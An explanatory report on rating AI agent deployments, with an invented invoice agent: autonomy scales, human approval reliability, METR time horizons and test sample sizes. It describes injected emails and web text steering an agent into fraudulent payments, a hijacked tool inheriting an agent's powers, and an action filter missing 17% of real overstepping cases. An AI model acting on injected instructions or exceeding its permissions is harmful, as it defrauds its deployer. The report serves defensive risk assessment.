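| L1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and do the work together |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for risky steps |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone while the user watches and can stop it |

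An invoice agent is at L4, the second-highest level on the scale, if it reads, matches and prepares everything itself and pays once a person approves. Its owners may still think of this arrangement as cautious. Publishing a level number without a description is also risky, because scales differ. In Tuan and Sanyal's envelope, an L2 agent acts alone within set bounds, which is well above L2 here.

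*The 2025 AI Agent Index* rated its 30 agents on this scale. It placed chat assistants at L1 to L3 because they typically carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents were at L4 to L5, and two of the five gave users no way to step in during a task. Business platforms were at L1 to L2 while a customer was designing an agent, but the finished agents often ran at L3 to L5. In six of these products, an event such as a new email could start the agent without human involvement.

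The business platforms are the most similar to the invoice agent, and they combine high autonomy with input from outsiders. On HubSpot's platform, for example, an agent's actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. A manager who saw approvals working during setup might not realise that they had stopped once the agent was in use.

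The same product can also cover several levels. The index rates ordinary search on Perplexity, an AI search service, at L2 and its deep research feature at L5. An envelope therefore has to state a level for each way of using a product. Stopping an agent is a separate matter. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four that could run by themselves.

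The scale does not measure harm. An L5 agent that sorts old invoices into folders is less dangerous than an L3 agent with the password to the bank account. A deployer can describe a limit using the levels, but has to use the task and test results to decide which level is safe.

### Starting low and widening

In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on how much authority to give agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should introduce agents in phases, extend access and autonomy as continued evaluation supports it, and reduce both after failures. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent,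 should decide which actions need approval.

One of the agencies' invented examples resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's powers, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A company ranking its agent's sources would do well to include the tools' replies, since somebody else may have written those too.

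The agencies do not specify how much evidence should justify each step up. Their advice to test agents at several levels of autonomy would help a deployer find a tested limit, but they do not give a target failure rate or a margin below that limit. They also warn that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. On a strict reading of their advice, the invoice agent should not make payments at all, because payments are not low-risk and involve sensitive data. Many companies would find that too restrictive, but they would have to produce their own evidence for going further.

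Suppose the invoice agent drafts 1,500 payments in its first three months and clerks have to correct three of them. That is good evidence about its ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about fraud, because few of the invoices will have been attacks. Criminals also have more to gain from deceiving an agent that can pay by itself, so attacks may become more frequent and more careful after the company raises the limit. The company cannot judge from the earlier record how the agent would handle those attacks, which is a reason to test it with simulated ones before each increase in its autonomy.

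### How much autonomy people grant

Users tend to give an agent more authority as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied use of its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, or from approver towards observer on the five-level scale. These users were mostly programmers, who can read what the agent is doing and usually undo it, whereas an accounts clerk cannot recall a payment so easily.

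The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Half of all turns still lasted less than about 45 seconds. Of the tool calls Anthropic examined from its business customers' software, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every check that customers had added in their own systems.

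The figures suggest that most users had so far let agents do much less on their own than the agents could. They also suggest that the most experienced users will push for more autonomy if an envelope permanently fixes it at a low level. The low limit may still be right, because a user who has seen hundreds of sessions go well has learned a lot about common mistakes but may never have encountered an attack.

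### Does approval make an agent safer?

The case for "pays after a person approves" assumes that the person checks. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The users may have clicked without reading, or 93% of the requests may have been fine. To tell which, researchers need cases where they know the right answer is no.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Even the experts accepted many errors that they would probably have avoided on their own.

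People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If this holds for payments, a clerk's approval will become less valuable as the agent improves, because bad drafts will become rarer and she will miss a larger share of them.

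However, people often heed warnings that usually signal a real problem. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) studied responses to more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users of Google Chrome clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption, but only about a quarter of warnings that a site was malicious. An invoice company might likewise get more careful checks from its clerk by asking her about 20 unusual payments a week, such as those to a new account, than by asking her about all 500. Ordinary software would have to select the 20 using fixed rules, because an agent that has followed a fraudster's instructions cannot be trusted to flag its own payment.

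Two measurements are enough to calculate the benefit of an approval step. If a clerk properly checks a share c of an agent's payments, and catches a share d of the bad ones she checks, the share of bad payments that get through is 1 − c × d. A clerk who checks every payment and catches 90% of the bad ones lets through 10%, so approval reduces bad payments by a factor of ten. If she checks only half, 55% get through, and the reduction is by a factor of less than two. Describing both arrangements in the envelope as "with human approval" hides most of this difference.

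Airports measure this by adding fictitious weapons to the X-ray images that staff examine. A company could do the same by adding fake bad payments to the clerk's queue and counting how many she approves. It could then publish the limit with a condition, such as no more than 50 approvals per clerk per day.

Developers have begun to replace some approvals with software. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode, one filter checks incoming material and another blocks dangerous actions. When the company introduced the mode in March 2026, it reported that the action filter missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That is a high rate for anything involving money, but a company can't tell whether its clerk does better unless it has tested her too.

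### Rating the two limits together

To rate the invoice agent, the company can combine the number of hostile messages with the share of bad payments that its clerk lets through. Suppose it expects one hostile message a year if the agent reads only the ledger, ten if the agent also reads known suppliers' emails, and a hundred if it also reads the web. Each message has a 0.5% chance of getting the agent to prepare a fraudulent payment. When the agent only drafts, the clerk looks up the account and makes the payment herself, and 5% of bad payments get past her. When she only approves the agent's payments, half of the bad ones get past her. When the agent pays alone, all of them go out.

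The company will accept a 6% chance per year of at least one fraudulent payment. It applies a margin of two and rates only combinations whose estimated chance is 3% or less.

| What the agent reads | Drafts a payment | Pays after a person approves | Pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger only | Allowed (0.03%) | Allowed with approval (0.25%) | Allowed (0.5%) |
| Also known suppliers' emails | Allowed (0.25%) | Allowed with approval (2.5%) | Not rated (4.9%) |
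| Also the open web | Allowed (2.5%) | Not rated (22%) | Not rated (39%) |

The margin excludes one cell, paying alone after reading suppliers' emails. Its 4.9% is within the 6% that the company accepts, but too close to that limit to publish. The margin would also cover an error as large as the one for Opus 5. If the true attack rate were 2.4 times the measured one, the two cells at 2.5% would rise to 5.8%, still just under the limit.

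Separate limits on input sources and autonomy could not reproduce this table. If the company published "may read the open web" and "may pay alone", together they would permit the combination with a 39% chance of fraud. To prevent that, the company would have to ban either web reading or unsupervised payment altogether, although each is acceptable in some combinations.

The estimates depend on the accuracy of the figures used to calculate them. If the clerk grew careless and let 90% of bad payments through, the middle cell would rise from 2.5% to 4.4% and the company would have to withdraw the rating, even though the agent had not changed. The table also applies to only one task. A more dangerous task, such as changing a supplier's bank details, would need its own table with lower tolerances.

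Finally, the company needs a rule for which row applies at any moment. Text can influence an agent for as long as it stays in the agent's memory, so the right row is the one for the least trusted source the agent has read since somebody last restarted it with an empty memory. An agent that looks up a supplier on the web in the morning and isn't restarted should still be in the bottom row when it processes the ledger that afternoon.

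## How could limits on task type and task length be set?

A deployer can restrict an agent to a list of permitted tasks or set a maximum task length. A length limit looks easier to derate because length is a number, like voltage, so a deployer can publish half the tested length. The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time.

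### Measuring a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It uses an expert's estimate for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. The set has about 230 tasks, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours.

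METR then plots the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length and fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / [1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ]

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. T₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the length at which p is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which p is 80%. The slope b describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Neither horizon is the time an agent can work alone, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

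| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

METR made all of these measurements. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) quotes the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum page *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the pair for GPT-5. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from METR's published estimates of how much measurement noise changes it.

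For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the permitted task length by a factor of ten. Much of that gap comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve of success against task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, a ratio of a little over four. The agent in the altered data was strictly better than the real one, but a deployer who copied a limit from the 50% horizon would have given it the stricter limit.

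### Where the tests run out

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and few come close. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long tasks are also more likely to have guessed lengths, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

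METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks, about 15% of the total, are left out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the difference to the model's skill at a handful of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A deployer who based a limit on these figures would need a safety factor of more than two for that error alone.

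By the middle of 2026, the best models had become too capable for existing tests to measure their limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, though the model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. When an agent passes nearly every task, the longest task in the set marks only the limit of the testing, and testers still don't know at what point the agent would fail.

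METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

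### Extrapolating from 50% to 99%

An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use to an accounts department. If the company requires 99% success, the agent's tested limit is its 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, and any margin must be subtracted from that length.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band. Almost all of the tasks would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. A deployer who wants the figure has to extrapolate from task lengths where agents fail often to lengths where they rarely fail, and people have proposed three curves for this.

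The simplest is Ord's. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. This would happen if a task were a string of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope. An agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. The horizon for a success rate of p is:

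T = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

At 99%, this gives about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The Weibull curve, which medical researchers and engineers use to study survival, allows the risk of failure to change as the task goes on. It adds one number, the shape k:

T = T₅₀ × [ln(p) / ln(0.5)]^(1/k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task proceeds, so the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord's formula predicts and worse on very short ones.

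METR's own curve is called log-logistic, because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of length. Rearranged to give the horizon, it becomes:

T = T₅₀ × [(1 − p) / p]^(1/b)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 600 minutes, or ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 193 minutes | 91 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |
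| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 150 minutes | 67 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.6 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 17 seconds |

Opus 4.6's tenfold ratio implies a slope of roughly 0.6. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about three at 80% success and by a factor of thirty at 99%. At 99%, a company could justify either "tasks of up to eight minutes" or "no tasks at all".

Ord has since abandoned the constant-hazard model. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with Weibull curves, and Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the result. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model, at about 0.6. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The value of k hardly changed as models improved over the years. People had a k of about 0.37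 on the same tasks, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data, but regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain. METR reached a similar conclusion when it left out one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the agent's results on the missing family. A log-logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models did best, with the Weibull close behind.

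The data cannot show which curve is correct. The tests are informative where agents succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, but the curves are nearly identical in that range. They differ where failures are rare, and a few hundred tasks in that range produce only a handful of failures, some of which may be due to faults in the tasks.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, waiting for better agents would raise reliability, as derating does. Under a constant hazard, it would take about 22 months for agents to go from 50% to 99% success on the same tasks. Under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, it would take about three years.

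### How much a shorter limit helps

A margin on task length also protects less than a margin on voltage. By the usual formula for capacitors, halving the voltage makes a capacitor last about eight times as long. If the hazard is constant, halving the length of a short task only halves the chance of failure. With a Weibull k of 0.6, it cuts the chance by a third, and the company would have to shorten its tasks by a factor of 46 to make failures ten times rarer.

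Lowering a limit on task length may barely reduce the failure rate over some ranges. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The paper found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. A company that lowered its limit from 30 minutes to 3 would have a nominal tenfold margin but nearly the same failure rate. Most of a clerk's tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes.

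An agent may also have some minimum failure rate, however short the task. One of the alternative curves METR tried assumes a maximum success rate of 99.5%, based partly on research into how often people slip on trivial jobs. If an agent's real maximum were 98%, no limit on task length could raise it to 99%, and the company would need a check on the output instead.

### Uneven ability on tasks of the same length

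Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a band that includes its 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 50% can therefore consist mostly of tasks on which the agent's result never varies. A length limit would treat all these tasks the same, but a deployer who tested each kind of task could permit the reliable third at full length and forbid the third it always failed, whatever their length.

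The differences are larger between fields. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An invoice agent that reads structured files may therefore need very different limits from one that clicks through the accounting software, even if both use the same model. METR also expects agents to do worse on ordinary jobs than on its tasks, which have clear instructions and are scored automatically.

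Coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers succeeded less often on longer tasks, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main results. In October, without a person stepping in, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also depended on the type of work. Between August and October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users.

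The October figures fall more slowly than they would under a constant hazard, where doubling the task length would have reduced 46% to 21%. Extrapolating from them with a Weibull or log-logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 10 to 17 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

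*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar figure. Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon works out at 12 minutes, while an extrapolation from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September. For the same models, Naam puts the ratio between the two horizons at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The comparison is loose because Naam reconstructed the longer horizons from a general index of AI capability, researchers may step in on tasks that the agent would have finished, and some tasks may have been impossible. Still, the gap is far larger than any ordinary margin would cover. A deployer should use METR's figures to compare models or follow their progress, and base its limits on tests of its own work.

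AI models are particularly weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In accounts work, deciding whether a supplier's excuse is believable takes a clerk only a minute, but it probably has more in common with these tasks than with fixing a program.

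### The cost of a mistake and the ease of checking

A 50% success rate can be good enough if someone can check the result quickly. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to find out why the ledger and a supplier's statement disagree. An agent finds the right explanation half the time, and she can check its answer in 5 minutes. If she gives every such job to the agent first, she spends 5 minutes checking each one and another 60 minutes redoing each one it gets wrong. That averages 35 minutes per job, a saving of 25. If checking also took 60 minutes, the average would be 90, which is 30 minutes longer than doing the job herself.

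The calculation assumes that she catches every wrong answer and that none does harm before she catches it. If either assumption is false, the required success rate is higher. METR writes that some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. Changing a supplier's bank details takes only five minutes, but it is one of these tasks because a wrong account number looks as plausible as the right one.

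A limit on task length also doesn't limit volume. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could split the work. By that definition, matching 500 invoices at two minutes each is a two-minute task. If 500 invoices arrive each week, an agent that gets 99% of them right will make five mistakes a week. A company that can tolerate only one mistake a week needs either a success rate of 99.8% or a way to catch four of the five.

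### Long inputs

A deployer can also limit the length of an agent's input. A model's context length is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. Developers advertise this figure, and several leading models have accepted a million tokens, or around 1,400 dense pages. Accuracy can fall long before the input reaches this maximum.

The NoLiMa test (Modarressi et al., 2025) hid one relevant sentence in a long text and used questions that shared almost no words with it, so a model could not find the answer by matching words. GPT-4o, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens, answered 99.3% of questions correctly on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The researchers defined a model's effective length as the longest text at which it kept at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its advertised limit.

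Newer models read long texts better, though unevenly. In one common test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce its answer to a particular one. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and scored 26.3% at a million. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and 18.5% for its older Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models accepted a million tokens, so the advertised input length would not have helped a deployer choose between them.

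The invoice company could measure its agent's effective length by giving it contracts of 10 to 300 pages, each stating the agreed price in different words from the invoice, and asking whether the invoice is correct. If accuracy stayed above 99% up to 80 pages and then fell, the tested limit would be 80 pages, and the company might publish a limit of 40. A wordier contract or a larger attachment would then still be within the tested range.

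Software can enforce a page limit because it can count pages before the agent starts. A limit on task length is harder to enforce because someone has to estimate how long the job would take a person. When METR compared its researchers' estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four. If a clerk estimates about as well, and is as likely to guess too low as too high, one job in ten would take a person more than four times as long as the clerk estimated. A 30-minute limit would therefore let through some two-hour jobs.

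The two lengths also affect each other. During a long task, an agent accumulates notes and tool outputs, which take up context. An agent that reads a 40-page contract accurately at the start of a job may read it less accurately after two hours of work, so the company should also test long documents late in long jobs.

### Which limits suit the invoice agent

A length limit suits a task that varies in size, gets harder as it grows, and contains something countable that increases with its size. Reconciling a supplier's statement, which means checking each line against the ledger, meets all three conditions. Suppose the agent gets every line right in 99% of statements with up to 100 lines, and the company sets its rated limit at half that length, 50 lines. These figures and the rest of the table are invented.

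| Task | Clerk's time | How a mistake comes to light | Rated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | About 2 minutes | Sometimes when the amounts differ | Yes, with contracts of up to 40 pages |
| Reconcile a supplier's statement | 10 minutes to several hours | Usually when the totals disagree | Up to 50 lines |
| Answer a supplier's query | 2 minutes to 2 hours | When the supplier complains, if it does | Up to 3 invoices per query |
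| Change a supplier's bank details | About 5 minutes | When the money is missing | No |

The agent may work on a statement that would take a clerk an hour, but it may not make a five-minute change to a supplier's bank details. Halving the time that change takes would not make it safer, because the risk is that the request is not genuine. A clerk checks this by calling the supplier on a number she already has.

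The limit of three invoices per query is the weakest entry because the number of invoices doesn't always determine how hard a query is. Questions about payment dates get harder with more invoices, but a dispute over a single damaged delivery can be hard too. The company could split the row in two, allowing questions about payment dates up to a tested number of invoices and sending every dispute to a person. It would have to make a similar split whenever an agent passed tests on one kind of query but failed them on another of the same length.

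## How much evidence does a margin need, and when does it fail to protect?

A deployer subtracts a margin from a tested limit, so the margin is only as reliable as the tests behind that limit. Any statistical claim about a failure rate requires a minimum number of test runs, which is larger than most people expect. The calculation also assumes that later use will resemble the test. This assumption is usually fair for a capacitor, but it can fail in several ways for an AI system.

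### Sample sizes for a claimed failure rate

Suppose an agent fails on a share ε of its tasks, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through N runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs so many clean runs that an agent failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

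Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below one in a thousand takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, after N runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/N. Engineers likewise need 299 samples of a metal to use the weakest sample's strength as a value that at least 99% of the metal will meet or exceed.

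*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this formula to work out when an operator may let an agent act without approval. After ten approved actions with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. For the kinds of action the paper considers, a flat requirement of ten approved actions provides between a fifteenth and a third of the evidence needed.

Any failure during the test raises the number of runs required.

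| Failures seen | Runs needed to claim less than 5% | Runs needed to claim less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A company that sees two failures in 400 runs has an observed failure rate of 0.5%. But an agent with a true failure rate of about 1.6% would fail two or fewer times in 400 runs one time in twenty, so the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1.6%.

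The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Suppose a company plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and continues to 473, hoping to see no more. An agent that fails 1% of the time now has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Repairing the agent after a failure and rerunning the same cases is worse, because the repair may have fixed only those cases.

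Repeated runs of the same task are also less independent than they look. A company could run each of 60 invoices five times and count 300 clean runs. If the agent's result on a given invoice never varies, the company has only 60 pieces of evidence, and the failure rate could be as high as 4.9%, rather than 1%. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees become too optimistic in this situation, which is common because modern agent evaluations usually repeat tasks.

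At 500 invoices a week, a 1% failure rate means about 65 mistakes a quarter. To show that the agent makes fewer than one a quarter on average, the company would need about 19,500 test runs without a mistake. No accounts department will prepare that many test invoices with known answers, so for rare and expensive mistakes the company will nearly always have less evidence than it needs for the claim it would like to make.

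### Choosing among several envelopes

A deployer usually tests more than one envelope. It may try ten, from narrow to wide, and publish the widest one that passes. Suppose all ten have a failure rate of 1%, just too high to accept. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, and the deployer will then publish an envelope with an unacceptable failure rate.

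The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates. Each of the ten envelopes must then pass a test that an agent failing 1% of the time would pass only 0.5% of the time:

N ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.99), which gives 528 clean runs for each envelope

Learn-then-Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, makes this into a general procedure. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* counts it among the mature tools for controlling error rates. The tester first assumes that every candidate is too risky. For each one, the tester calculates the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the failure rate were exactly at the tolerance. The tester accepts a candidate only if this chance is small enough after a correction for the number tried. With 95% confidence, all the accepted candidates are within the tolerance, so the deployer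 may pick whichever it prefers.

When envelopes have a natural order, another correction requires fewer runs. The tester fixes the order in advance, from narrowest to widest, tests each envelope at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. Each envelope then needs only 299 clean runs. The first envelope that is too risky has only a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the tester never reaches the wider ones. If somebody changes the order after seeing the data, 299 runs are no longer enough.

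### Rating the invoice agent

The invoice company can now replace its earlier assumptions with test counts, though these too are invented. It starts with supplier statements. A statement counts as a failure if any line is wrong, and the company will accept failures in at most 1% of statements. At each length, it tests 700 different old statements whose correct answers it knows. It decides before testing that it will start with the shortest statements and work up.

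| Lines per statement | Wrong statements out of 700 | Observed rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | Yes |
| 50 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | Yes |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% | Yes |
| 150 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | No |

The tested limit is 100 lines because the upper bound at 150 lines is above 1%. The observed rate at 150 lines is below 1%, so a company that looked only at that column would have accepted 150. Dividing the tested limit by a safety factor of two gives a rated limit of 50 lines.

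Fixing the order changed both limits. An agent that gets 1% of 100-line statements wrong would make two or fewer mistakes in 700 about 2.9% of the time. That is below the 5% threshold but above the 1.25% the company would have had to use if it had split the 5% among four lengths. With that stricter threshold, the tested limit would have been 50 lines and the rated limit 25.

These counts don't show that the agent is safer at 50 lines than at 100. The difference between one failure and two could easily be chance, and the company would need about 13,000 statements at each length to have a good chance of confirming a real difference of that size. The company should present the factor of two as a judgement, based on the expectation that some real statements will be messier than the old ones in the test and that the agent can tolerate more mess in a shorter statement.

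Next come reading and paying. The company sends the agent 1,300 different simulated frauds, and two of them get it to prepare a fraudulent payment. The observed rate is 0.15% and the upper bound is just under 0.5%. It then hides 100 bad payments among those its clerk approves, and she lets 41 through, for an upper bound of just under 50%. If ten hostile messages a year arrive in known suppliers' emails, the chance of at least one fraudulent payment a year is at most:

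1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.5)¹⁰ = 2.5%

The company accepts up to 6% and applies a safety factor of two, so the figure must be 3% or lower to qualify for the rating. Without the clerk it is 4.9%, which is below 6% but above 3%. The tested limit therefore allows the agent to pay alone, while the rated limit requires a person's approval first.

This calculation multiplies two bounds, each with a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence in the result may be only 90%. Using 97.5% bounds restores 95% confidence and raises the estimate to 2.8%, which still qualifies. But no test supports the figure of ten hostile messages. With fifteen, the original estimate would be 3.7% and the company would have to withdraw the rating.

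For its other two tasks the company uses the sample sizes above, with a tolerance of 1% for matching invoices and 5% for queries. The complete rating is:

| Use | Test result | Tested limit | Rated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a supplier's statement | 2 wrong in 700 | 100 lines | 50 lines |
| Match an invoice using a contract | 0 wrong in 300 | 80 pages | 40 pages |
| Answer a query about payment dates | 1 wrong in 93 | 6 invoices | 3 invoices |
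| Pay invoices that arrive in known suppliers' emails | 2 of 1,300 frauds worked; clerk missed 41 of 100 | Pays alone | Pays after a person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not tested | None | Not permitted |

Each row has its own 5% chance of error. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator has to either divide the 5% among its claims or accept that the guarantee covers each claim separately. The invoice company has done the latter, so a reader should have less than 95% confidence that all the rows are right.

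### Repeated runs in the Princeton reliability study

The rating treats each task as passed or failed, but an agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. Researchers at Princeton University studied how often this happens with agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released in February 2026 and later corrected and extended). The agents attempted 165 open-ended research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, simulated faults in a fifth of tool calls, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

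The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The models' average scores across both benchmarks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

GPT-5.5 had a consistency score of 0.83 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *taubench airline* page for that model. By the formula, this means the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 18% and 27% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of runs successfully, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.2, but its consistency was only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 0.80. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of approaching a task.

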